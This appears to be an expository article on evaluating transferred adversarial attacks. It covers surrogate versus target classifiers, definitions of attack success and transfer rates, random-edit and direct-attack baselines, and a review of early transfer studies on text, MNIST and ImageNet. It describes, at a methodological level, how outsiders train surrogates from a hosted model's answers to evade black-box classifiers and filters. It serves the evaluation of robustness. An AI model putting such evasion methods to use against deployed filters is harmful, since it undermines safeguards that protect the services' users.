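# Comparing Surrogate and Target Models on Clean and Adversarially Perturbed Text

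## The measurements and what each comparison shows

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Sentiment classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, topic classifiers sort news stories into categories such as sport or business, and inference classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most are neural networks trained on labeled examples. Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which is the share of unseen texts it labels correctly.

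A model's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy on deliberately edited text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020), which describes an open-source library for making such edits, gives an example from film reviews. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", it labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence. This edit is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a model mislabel it while the correct label stays the same.

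The idea of an adversarial perturbation comes from image classification. An image is a list of numbers, so an attacker can add a small vector Δx to the image x and keep the length of Δx under some limit ε. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that this doesn't carry over to text, because nobody can add a small number to a word and there is no standard distance between two sentences. They counted character edits instead, and produced misspellings such as "herat" for "heart". Other attacks swap in synonyms and treat the result as valid if the sentence keeps its meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* sorts text attacks by these two kinds of similarity, visual and semantic. With either kind, software can only estimate whether the original label is still correct after the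 edit, so human readers are needed to confirm it.

### Testing one model through another

Morris and colleagues break an attack on a text classifier into a goal (such as causing any wrong label), constraints on the edits, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that repeatedly queries the model to choose among them. The search therefore needs access to the model, and outsiders often have very little. Gao and colleagues give the example of Perspective API, a Google service that predicts whether a message is toxic. It runs on cloud servers, and users cannot see its structure or parameters.

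Even plain queries can be scarce. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) list rate limits, the cost of queries and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion as reasons. Sometimes the attacker cannot query at all, for instance when they have only one try at getting malware past a victim's filter.

An attacker can get around this by searching for perturbations that fool a surrogate, a second model that does the same task, and then trying the resulting texts on the target, the model of interest. In some papers, the surrogate is called the "source" or "substitute" and the target is called the "victim." The attack transfers if the texts that fool the surrogate also fool the target.

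Attackers can get a surrogate in several ways. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained theirs on separate data of the same kind as the target's, without querying the target. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes a similar method, using outside datasets, for attackers who don't already have a surrogate. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had the target label inputs they chose and trained the surrogate on those labels, which took 800 queries each for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. An evaluation should report whether the target's labels were used to train the surrogate, because transfer rates obtained with them are not comparable with those obtained without querying the target.

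The surrogate can be much simpler than the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, as a surrogate for large language models that classify network traffic. Its attacks succeeded about as often as those from a surrogate made of decision trees, with average success rates of 0.505 and 0.501 across eight combinations of model and dataset.

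Besides assessing security, such tests can help show whether two models share weaknesses. Researchers with full access to both models run them for this purpose, and *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) interprets a high transfer rate as a sign of shared weaknesses.

### The quantities, worked out on 1,000 texts

Here s is the surrogate, t is the target, x is a clean text, x′ is its perturbed version and y is the correct label. Then s(x) is the label the surrogate gives to the clean text, and s(x) = y means that label is correct.

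In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 texts, the surrogate labels 900 correctly and the target labels 880. Both label 830 of the texts correctly, and these form the jointly correct set.

| Clean texts | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 830 | 50 | 880 |
| Target wrong | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The attacker searches for a perturbation of each of the 900 texts that the surrogate gets right, and finds one that fools it for 720. The other 100 need no attack, since the surrogate mislabels them anyway; TextAttack skips such texts too. Suppose that the 180 texts on which the search failed also stay as they were. Then x′ = x for 280 texts, and only 720 texts change. (This is a convention. An evaluator could also send the target the last unsuccessful attempt for each of the 180, and would probably get a somewhat different accuracy.)

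Now the target labels the 720 perturbed texts. It had 660 of them right when they were clean and 60 wrong.

| Target on the clean version | Texts | Wrong after the attack | Right after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 660 | 248 | 412 |
| Wrong | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Total | 720 | 300 | 420 |

The bottom right of the table shows eight texts that the target got wrong when they were clean but gets right after they are perturbed. The attacker chose the edits to push the surrogate away from the correct label, and they may not push the target the same way.

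Four quantities describe a single model m, either s or t. In the formulas, n(…) is the number of texts that meet the condition in parentheses, and N is the number of texts in the test set.

| Quantity | Formula | Surrogate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | n(m(x) = y) / N | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after attack | n(m(x′) = y) / N | 18.0% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − accuracy after attack | 72.0 points | 24.0 points |
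| Attack success rate | n(m(x) = y and m(x′) ≠ y) / n(m(x) = y) | 80.0% | 28.2% |

The target's 64.0% accuracy comes from 640 correct answers on 1,000 texts. These are the 220 it had right among the 280 unchanged texts, 412 of the 660 changed texts it originally had right, and 8 changed texts it originally had wrong.

Attack success rate excludes texts that the model already got wrong before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that including them would let accuracy on clean text confound the result. *CPInj* (2026), which studies attacks on prompts that several users of a language model write together, still uses this definition, counting an attack as successful when a previously correct answer becomes incorrect after the attack.

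Some papers use "attack success rate" for a different measurement. In a TextAttack run on 200 film reviews, the classifier labelled 157 correctly (78.5%) and the attack made it misclassify 128 of those. The remaining 29 give an accuracy after attack of 14.5%, and the attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the term for the drop in accuracy, which here would be 64.0 points. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the successes by all the selected texts, which here gives 128/200, also 64.0%. (Its "accuracy before attack" is the mean of the model's prediction scores, not the share of correct labels.) Readers who compare success rates across papers without checking the denominators can easily mistake this 17.5-point gap for a difference in results.

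For an attack on the model itself, the success rate is the accuracy drop divided by the clean accuracy, which is 64.0/78.5 in that run and 72.0/90.0 for the surrogate in the worked example. This formula doesn't work for a transferred attack. The success rate on the target is 28.2%, but the target's accuracy drop divided by its clean accuracy is 27.3%, because the eight recovered texts offset some of the lost accuracy.

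### Rates of transfer

Two more quantities involve both models. Let F be the set of 720 texts on which the attack fooled the surrogate, meaning that s(x) = y and s(x′) ≠ y.

Raw transfer rate = n(x in F and t(x′) ≠ y) / n(x in F) = 300/720 = 41.7%

Conditional transfer rate = n(x in F and t(x) = y and t(x′) ≠ y) / n(x in F and t(x) = y) = 248/660 = 37.6%

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call the raw rate the "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* and describe it as the most popular measure of transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) use the conditional rate as their definition in *LOTOS*, a paper on groups of image classifiers, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats it.

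The raw rate is flawed because it counts mistakes the target was already making. In the example, the target mislabeled 60 of the 720 clean texts, so an attack that changed nothing would score 60/720, or 8.3%. This flaw matters more with a weak target. If the target labels only half of the 720 clean texts correctly and the perturbations have no effect on it, the raw rate is 50% and the conditional rate is zero.

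So there are four figures for one attack on one target, and each suits a different purpose.

The drop of 24.0 points over all 1,000 texts measures how much worse the target does on this workload, which matters to whoever runs the target. The attack changed 72% of the texts, and the target lost 33.3 points on those, so the overall drop is 0.72 × 33.3 = 24.0 points. A stronger attack on the surrogate would increase the drop by changing more texts, even if each perturbed text were no more likely to transfer.

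On the 720 texts that changed, the target's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. This 33.3-point drop is the net loss on perturbed text, and it excludes unchanged texts. It equals 248 losses minus 8 recoveries, or 240 out of 720 texts.

The conditional rate of 37.6% is the one to use for transfer because it measures how often a perturbation that fools the surrogate also makes the target get wrong an input it had classified correctly. The raw rate of 41.7% suits an attacker who wants wrong labels, whether or not the perturbation caused them, but it should not be read as the effect of the perturbation.

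Several published definitions differ from both. *TRS* (2021) uses a joint probability, the share of all inputs that both models get right before the attack and wrong after it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that this depends on both models' accuracy and on the attack's strength against the surrogate, so it cannot be used to compare transfer between settings. A variation on the example supports their objection. Suppose a weaker attack fools the surrogate on half as many texts, 330 of which the target originally got right, and 124 of those transfer. The conditional rate is still 37.6%, but the joint rate falls from 24.8% to 12.4%. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* takes the inputs that both models originally got right and measures the share that the target gets wrong after the attack, whether or not the surrogate was fooled.

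Studies differ in what they count as an error. The formula of Papernot and colleagues counts a transfer whenever the target's label changes, t(x) ≠ t(x′), whether or not either label is correct, although their tables report misclassified inputs. Under that formula, the eight recoveries count as transfers. The 52 texts that the target misclassified both before and after the edit count only if its wrong label changed. Suya and colleagues measure errors against the true label and note that the various definitions agree if the evaluator starts with correctly labelled inputs and the edit doesn't change the true label.

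| How transfer is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer rate | 300/720 | 41.7% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 248/660 | 37.6% |
| Label changes among the 720, in a task with two labels | 256/720 | 35.6% |
| Share of the jointly correct set | 248/830 | 29.9% |
| Joint probability over all texts | 248/1,000 | 24.8% |

All five rows describe the same event.

### The measurement that is easy to leave out

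Many evaluations measure the surrogate's accuracy on clean text and the target's accuracy on both clean and perturbed text. They also need the surrogate's accuracy on perturbed text to distinguish an attack that failed to transfer from one that never worked. For example, the target's accuracy might fall only from 88% to 86% under attack. If the surrogate's accuracy collapsed, the attack worked on the surrogate but failed to transfer because the target did not share its weakness. But if the surrogate's accuracy also barely changed, there was no working attack to transfer.

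In the worked example, the surrogate's accuracy on the perturbed text is 18.0%, so the attack clearly worked on the model it was built against. Early transfer tables for image classifiers also included this measurement. In the tables by Papernot and colleagues, each row is a surrogate and each column is a target. When a table pairs every model with itself, the diagonal shows how each surrogate does on its own perturbed inputs. For the comparison between models of one type, they also tuned the adjustable attacks until the success rates on the diagonal were close to 100%, so a low rate elsewhere in the row could only mean poor transfer. *VertAttack* (2024), which attacks text classifiers, uses the same layout and reports accuracy drops of up to 90 points when the attacked and tested models are the same.

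Some studies keep only the perturbed texts that fooled the surrogate. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, attacked 1,000 test texts per surrogate and tested the other models on 500 randomly chosen successes. The surrogate's accuracy on texts selected this way is always zero, so it is uninformative. Readers instead need to know how many attempts it took to collect the successes. An attack that fools the surrogate on 720 of 900 texts could have the same conditional transfer rate as one that fools it on only 90, but the first would be a much greater threat.

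It also helps to record the results for each text. If the evaluator sends the target every perturbed text, including those that did not fool the surrogate, two accuracies alone cannot show how many of the target's errors are on texts that did.

### Surrogate and target on clean text

Both models can do the task, with accuracies of 90.0% and 88.0% on clean text. Poor accuracy in the surrogate would leave few texts to attack, and in the target it would inflate the raw transfer rate.

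The two percentages do not establish how often the models agree. With 900 and 880 correct answers out of 1,000, both models could be correct on anywhere from 780 to 880 texts. Exactly one model would be correct on 220 texts at the low end of that range and on 20 at the high end. The actual figure is 120 (the 70 and the 50 in the first table). If the models made their errors independently, both would be expected to be correct on 792 texts. They are both correct on 830, which means that they tend to make errors on the same texts, though not overwhelmingly.

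Agreement is the share of texts on which both models give the same label, right or wrong. Both models are correct on 830 texts and both are wrong on 50. If there are only two labels, they must also agree on those 50, so agreement is 88.0%. With more labels, agreement is between 83.0% and 88.0%, depending on how often the models give the same wrong label.

Clean accuracy may predict transfer to some extent. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that two models' decision boundaries become more alike as the models become more accurate, which makes transfer more likely. But this is a tendency across models and is little help in predicting which individual inputs will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights. When perturbed inputs that fooled no target were excluded, the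 surrogates agreed on which ones transferred in 27% of cases, and in 14% when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label.

### The target before and after

The target's accuracy on the 1,000 test texts fell from 88.0% when all were clean to 64.0% after 720 of them were perturbed, a drop of 24.0 points. Both accuracies have to be measured on the same texts. Subtracting the accuracy on the 720 perturbed texts (58.3%) from the clean accuracy on all 1,000 (88.0%) gives 29.7 points, which is neither the drop for the whole set nor the 33.3-point drop for the 720. The surrogate classified all 720 correctly when they were clean, so they are probably easier than average, and the target's clean accuracy on them is higher too. Confidence intervals and paired tests are needed to judge whether a drop of a given size could be due to chance.

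The drop in accuracy does not show what caused it. Edits make text unusual, and a brittle classifier may misclassify any unusual text, regardless of who chose the edits or which model they were meant to fool. A perturbation may also have changed the text's meaning, in which case the prediction scored as an error is correct.

### The surrogate and the target on the same perturbed texts

After the attack, the surrogate's accuracy is 18.0% and the target's is 64.0%. The search looked for edits that would break the surrogate, and stopped only when it found one or gave up. The target was tested only on the resulting edits, so the gap doesn't show that the target is more robust. If the roles were swapped, the target would probably look like the weaker model. Yuan and colleagues found that transfer between text classifiers is not symmetric, so we can't infer the result in one direction from the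 result in the other.

The comparison shows how often perturbation causes errors in the surrogate but not in the target. The surrogate is wrong on all 720 perturbed texts, while the target is wrong on 41.7% of them. Both models were right on the clean versions of 660 of these texts, and in 412 of those cases only the surrogate was wrong after perturbation.

A high transfer rate can be misleading, as Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) describe for images in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* If the surrogate is robust and the target is weak, fooling the surrogate takes a large perturbation, and one that large fools the target almost regardless of its direction. The transfer rate is then high even though the surrogate is a poor guide to the target's particular weaknesses. In text, the size of the perturbation is roughly the share of words that the attack replaces.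 *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* reports that share alongside the success rate, and it is just as necessary for interpreting a transfer rate.

### Random changes as a control

To measure how much of the attack's damage any edits would do, the evaluator makes random changes to the same texts. These should match the attacker's changes in number and kind. If the attack replaces three words with synonyms from a list, the control replaces three randomly chosen words with synonyms from the same list.

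In the example, the random-change control turns 40 of the target's 660 correct answers into wrong ones, or 6.1%. The attack managed 248, or 37.6%. The difference of 31.5 points is what the choice of edits added, and most of the damage is therefore not plain fragility. Had the control flipped 230 of the 660, the conditional transfer rate would be exactly the same 37.6%, and the sensible conclusion would be that this target cannot cope with edited text. (The subtraction works on rates. The 40 texts need not be among the 248, and a second random draw would flip a somewhat different set, so it is worth making several.)

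Random baselines appeared early in work on text attacks. Gao and colleagues compared their misspelling attack with one, and *TextBugger* (2018) gives figures for three sentiment classifiers on two sets of film reviews. Random changes to 10% of the words succeeded between 0.8% and 2.7% of the time. The attack succeeded between 80.2% and 95.2% of the time, and in five of the six cases it changed fewer than 10% of the words. Random changes therefore explain very little of the attack's success, but these attacks were made directly on the classifiers being tested. A transferred attack does less damage, so random changes account for a larger share of it and the control matters more.

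The control is also weaker than it looks, because most words in a review have little bearing on its sentiment and random edits mostly land on those. An attacker instead picks words like "perfect" and "awful", which any competent sentiment classifier depends on. Beating the control therefore shows that the attacker picked words that matter to the target, but not that the target shares some quirk of the surrogate. A stricter control would edit the same words as the attack and choose only the replacements at random.

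### The direct attack as a reference

A transfer rate of 37.6% might be close to the highest success rate possible against the target, or far below it. To find out, the evaluator attacks the target directly, allowing the same kind and number of edits.

Suppose such a direct attack breaks 600 of the 660 correct answers. The transferred texts broke 248, about 41% as many, so hiding the model from outsiders protects it considerably. If the direct attack breaks only 270, the transferred texts broke about 92% as many. The target is then fairly robust, but hiding it adds almost no protection.

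For inputs made of continuous numbers there is a reason to treat the direct attack as a ceiling. Demontis and colleagues look at the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the two models' losses, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each loss fastest. An attacker who may move the input a distance ε moves it along gₛ, since that is the only gradient available. To a first approximation the target's loss then rises by

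ε (gₛ · gₜ) / ‖gₛ‖ = ε ‖gₜ‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖gₜ‖

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The right-hand side is the rise under a direct attack. So the transferred attack does a fraction cos θ of the direct damage, and it reaches the ceiling only if the gradients point the same way. The formula also separates two things that a transfer rate lumps together: how vulnerable the target is to anybody (‖gₜ‖), and how well the surrogate points to its weak spots (cos θ).

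Text is discrete, and text attacks usually rely on greedy or otherwise incomplete searches. A direct attack on the target model can therefore miss a successful perturbation that a text transferred from the surrogate happens to contain. This makes the direct attack's success rate a reference point for transfer success, but not a strict upper limit.

Some measures include the reference in the score itself. One measure in the survey by Gu and colleagues divides the change in the target's output under the transferred attack by the change under a direct attack. Maho and colleagues use two references. Their score is 1 if the transferred attack needs no more distortion than an attack with full access to the target, and 0 if it needs as much as an attack that can only query the target. The distortions needed by these two reference attacks can differ widely. For one image classifier, the full-access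 attack reached a 50% success rate at a distortion of 0.19, while the query-only attack needed 9.7. The score falls below zero when the surrogate is so poorly chosen that querying the target would have worked better.

Any such comparison is fair only if the same edits are permitted on both sides. TextAttack recommends against comparing ready-made attacks directly, because published attacks set different constraints and a higher success rate may only reflect looser limits. Similarly, a direct attack that may change 20% of the words is not comparable to a transferred attack limited to 10%, and an attack is not comparable to a random control that makes fewer changes.

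Yuan and colleagues use another reference, the base transfer rate. To measure it, they train two copies of the target from different random starts, attack one copy and test the texts on the other. In their illustration, texts made against model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. C falls 20 points short of the base rate for A and 10 points short for B, so by this measure it is the better surrogate for B. Its texts fool A more often because A is more vulnerable. Transfer can also exceed the base rate, as it did for some of their targets when the texts were made against a well-chosen group of other models.

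## The first transfer tables, 2013 to 2017

Most of these measurements come from work on images and malware. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) already used the word "surrogate". It studied classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, under two assumptions about the attacker. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the target and lowers its score for "malicious" step by step. With limited knowledge, the attacker collects similar files, trains a surrogate on them and lowers the surrogate's score instead. Both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change a file, so the direct attack is a fair baseline for the transferred one.

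### Errors on images made for another model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, presented such tests as a table of surrogates against targets. They trained six classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Three were linear, meaning they score each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels, and differed only in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. The others were two networks with two hidden layers each and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each classifier, the researchers searched for the smallest image changes that would bring its accuracy to zero, then tested the other five on the changed images.

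One table gives the errors on clean images, and another gives the errors on perturbed images, with two rows of random (Gaussian) noise as a control. The two tables are combined here for three of the six classifiers so that they can be read together. The size of a change to an image is its standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images shown | Size of change | Error of linear classifier, weak decay | Error of linear classifier, strong decay | Error of two-layer network |
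|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Stronger noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% |
| Made for the weak-decay classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% |
| Made for the strong-decay classifier | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Made for the two-layer network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% |

Images made for the weak-decay classifier, FC10(10⁻⁴) in the paper, barely transfer to the strong-decay one, FC10(1). They cause 22.7% error in FC10(1), but it already mislabels 21.2% of its clean training images and between 18.3% and 22.7% of the noisy ones.

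Adversarial images made for the two-layer network, FC100-100-10, cause 28.9% error in FC10(10⁻⁴). This is only about six points above 22.7%, but it means something different because FC10(10⁻⁴) misclassifies only 6.7% of clean images. Even if all those errors persisted, 22.2 points would be new. Noise about five times as large causes only 15.6% error.

Oddly, weak noise seems to reduce the error of both linear classifiers, probably because of sampling. Nearly all the percentages for perturbed images are multiples of 1/256 to within rounding, which suggests that each comes from 256 images, whereas the clean errors describe the whole training set. An error rate near 20% on 256 images is uncertain by about five points either way. That is more than the 1.5-point rise in FC10(1) but much less than the 22-point rise in FC10(10⁻⁴).

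FC10(1) looks like the best surrogate of the three, although it is by far the least accurate. But fooling it took larger changes, so its adversarial images are perturbed more than twice as much as the other models' images. The table can't show whether they transfer better because of the model or because of the larger perturbations.

The six classifiers shared their training data, so they might have learned the same quirks from it. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in design, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test images. Adversarial images made for A caused 5.9% error in C, against 2.4% for noise of the same size. When the researchers scaled every perturbation to a size of 0.1 without changing its direction, C's error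 rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%.

Sharing training data increased transfer. The differently designed network trained on the same half went from 26.2% error to 98% when the perturbations were made longer. But the perturbations clearly transferred without shared data too. Since the error for the same two models can be 5.9% or 43% depending on the length of the perturbation, we can learn very little about the models from a transfer rate without a perturbation size.

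### Fixed step sizes and shared wrong answers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Since the experimenter sets ε, changes made with different surrogates can be the same size, which is not possible when searching for the smallest change.

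The paper also offered an explanation of transfer. If a classifier's score is the weighted sum w · x, a perturbation η adds w · η to it. When every element of η is ε in size and has the same sign as the matching weight, the score grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. Tiny changes to hundreds of pixels therefore add up to a large change in the score. The perturbation does not have to fit the model exactly, because any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient will work if ε is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave in much the same linear way and that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so one direction can fool several of them.

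If that is right, the models should also tend to agree on the wrong label. The researchers made adversarial images against a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near particular points. On the images that fooled the deep network, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures depend both on how often the second model is wrong and on which wrong label it gives. Among images that both models got wrong, the linear classifier matched the deep network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time, compared with 11% if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The linear classifier still agrees more often, as the explanation predicts, but by a much smaller factor.

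Another of their experiments compared an ordinary network with one trained on perturbed images to harden it. Direct attacks caused 89.4% error in the ordinary network and 17.9% in the hardened one. Images made for the hardened network caused 40.9% error in the ordinary one, and images made for the ordinary network caused 19.6% in the hardened one. Transfer was therefore far from symmetric, and the transferred attack on the hardened network caused slightly more error than the direct one. A direct attack sets an upper limit on the error from transferred attacks only if it finds the worst perturbation, and a single gradient step often doesn't, even with continuous inputs.

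### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

Both of these papers gave the surrogate a proper labeled training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did without one. Their target was a digit classifier that a company called MetaMind trained and hosted, with an accuracy of 94.97%, and they could see only its labels. They started from 150 digit images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then shifted each image slightly in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, asked the target to label the new images too, and trained again. (Later experiments apply the idea to text, training surrogates on a text model's answers.)

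After six rounds, the surrogate had a clean accuracy of 81.20%. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00%. The paper calls the surrogate's error on perturbed images the "success rate" and the target's error on them "transferability". With ε = 0.3, transferability was 84.24% for the better surrogate and 78.72% for the worse one. The two surrogates therefore differed by 14 points in clean accuracy but by less than six in transferability. In a similar test with road signs, the least accurate of three surrogates (60.12%) transferred at least as well as the other two (both 71.42%). Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy and its transferability are not strongly correlated. This is plausible for these surrogates because they are trained to match the target's outputs rather than the true labels.

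The same paper shows why it is useful to report the direct attack, the surrogate's own error and the transferred attack together. The researchers hardened a target of their own by training it on images perturbed with ε = 0.15 or ε = 0.3, then attacked it with ε = 0.3.

| Perturbation used in hardening | Error of target, direct attack | Error of surrogate on its own images | Error of target, transferred attack |
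|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.15 | 10.12% | 94.91% | 38.54% |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.91% | 93.55% | 1.31% |

In the top row, the transferred attack did nearly four times as much damage to the target as the direct attack, which alone would make the target look fairly robust. The paper attributes this to gradient masking. Training had flattened the loss around each image, so the direct attack had no useful gradient to follow, but the weak spots remained and the surrogate's gradient led to them. In the bottom row, the attack worked about as well on the surrogate but hardly at all on the target, so that target does resist this attack.

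### Transfer within and between kinds of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, from the same year, Papernot and colleagues extended the table to five kinds of classifier: deep neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples), decision trees, and nearest neighbors (which copy the label of the most similar training image).

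To compare models of the same kind, they split 50,000 MNIST training images into five disjoint subsets of 10,000 and trained one model of each of the five kinds on every subset. This gave 25 models in total and a five-by-five matrix for each kind. They perturbed all 10,000 test images against every model. When images perturbed against one logistic regression model were given to another, the error rate was always above 94%. Between deep networks, it was at least 49%. The other three kinds were more resistant to transferred images. Because no two models in a matrix shared a training image, the experiment confirmed on a larger scale what Szegedy and colleagues had found with two halves of the training set.

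These rates are shares of misclassified images, whereas the paper's formal definition counts changed predictions. In its attack on a classifier hosted by Google, the two measures could differ by up to about 8 percentage points. The classifier had a clean accuracy of 92%, so it misclassified about 800 of the 10,000 test images before the attack, and it misclassified 88.94% of the perturbed images. If all 800 kept their wrong labels, the attack changed about 81% of the predictions. If the attack corrected all 800, it changed about 97%. The true figure is somewhere in that range, but the published rates aren't enough to calculate it.

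To compare different kinds of model, the researchers trained one of each kind on all 50,000 images. They also added as a target a committee of the five models, which outputs their most common label. The matrix has no row for the committee because they had no method for attacking it directly. Logistic regression was a strong surrogate here too. Adversarial images made with it caused error rates of 91.43% in the support vector machine, 87.42% in the decision tree and 44.14% in the committee.

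A fair comparison between rows needs perturbations of similar size, so they tuned the attacks until the total change to an image averaged 11.5% on their measure. They could not do this for the decision tree, because the attack on it has no setting for the size of the change. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels, and the attack finds a nearby branch that ends in a different label and alters only the pixels needed to reach it. The average change was 1.05%, about a tenth of the others, so a low transfer rate in the tree's row may mean that trees are poor surrogates or just that the changes were small.

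Matching the sizes also meant that most of the images made with the deep network as the surrogate failed to fool it. No set of images in this matrix, including that one, caused more than 38.27% error in the deep network. In the matrices for models of one kind, the researchers had tuned the attacks to fool the surrogate almost every time. An evaluator usually can't hold both the size of the perturbation and its success on the surrogate constant.

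The paper ends with attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers. The surrogates started from 100 images, and three rounds of additions, each doubling the set, brought the total to 800 queries. With a logistic regression surrogate, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the perturbed images and Google's 88.94%. With a deep network surrogate, the rates were 87.44% and 84.50%. Clean errors explain little of this, since both targets were about 92% accurate. Noise probably explains little too. Amazon's documentation revealed that its classifier was a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, and noise of the same size as this attack, 0.3, caused 15.6% error in their weak-decay version. Being the same kind of model as Amazon's classifier probably helped the logistic regression surrogate, but an attacker can't count on such a match.

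### Images that every model gets right

Errors on clean inputs complicate all of these tables. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls any image an attack produces a "candidate" adversarial image, and focuses mainly on candidates that the model got wrong after getting the clean version right. In its experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, attacks that took many small steps could fool the surrogate more than 99% of the time. But they transferred somewhat less well than attacks that took one large step, so success on the surrogate does not show which attack will transfer best.

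Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks on 100 images drawn at random from those that all five classified correctly. This removed clean errors from the sample and extended the jointly correct set from two models to five. They reasoned that transfer between two models means little for an image that neither can classify correctly.

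Every model starts at 100% accuracy, so any error on a perturbed image is new. The accuracy drop, the error rate and the attack success rate on the target are therefore the same number. If the attack also fools the surrogate every time, the raw and conditional transfer rates equal that number too. The results below are for images made against ResNet-152, one of the networks. Perturbation size is again a standard deviation or a similar measure, but now on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

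| Target | Clean accuracy, all validation images | On the 100 images with noise (size 23.6) | After large attack (size 22.8) | After small attack (size 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 73.8% | 85.5% | 13% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 78.3% | 18% | 87% |
| VGG-16 | 68.3% | 73.6% | 19% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.7% | 66.8% | 11% | 96% |

Both attacks fooled ResNet-152 on all 100 images. The large attack transferred 81% to 89% of the time, and the small one 4% to 14%.

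Liu and colleagues observed that images made for one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to the other ResNets than images made for unrelated designs did. In this table, the large attack even affects GoogLeNet most, but GoogLeNet is also the most sensitive to noise, which alone lowers its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 14.5 for ResNet-101. Under the small attack, the order is reversed, and the two ResNets are affected most. Shared weaknesses may matter more when perturbations are small, and general fragility may matter more when they are large. With only 100 images, though, a difference between 14 errors and 4 is suggestive at best.

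The jointly correct set leaves out hard inputs. VGG-16 gets 68.3% of the validation images right, so at least 31.7% of them could never enter the sample. The excluded images are probably closer to some model's decision boundary and easier to push into an error. If so, the sample understates how often the attack would work on all the images that a given target gets right. The set also depends on which models are in the study. Adding a weak sixth network would shrink the set and could change every cell in the table, including those for pairs that don't involve it. Because the sample contains no clean errors, it also can't contain recoveries, where the attack corrects a mistake.

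Transfer depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* tested 100 target models and found that different perturbations of the same image transferred about equally often, while rates varied widely between images. Perturbed versions of a few images transferred to many models, but those of most images transferred to hardly any. Later test protocols refine the sampling rules partly for this reason.

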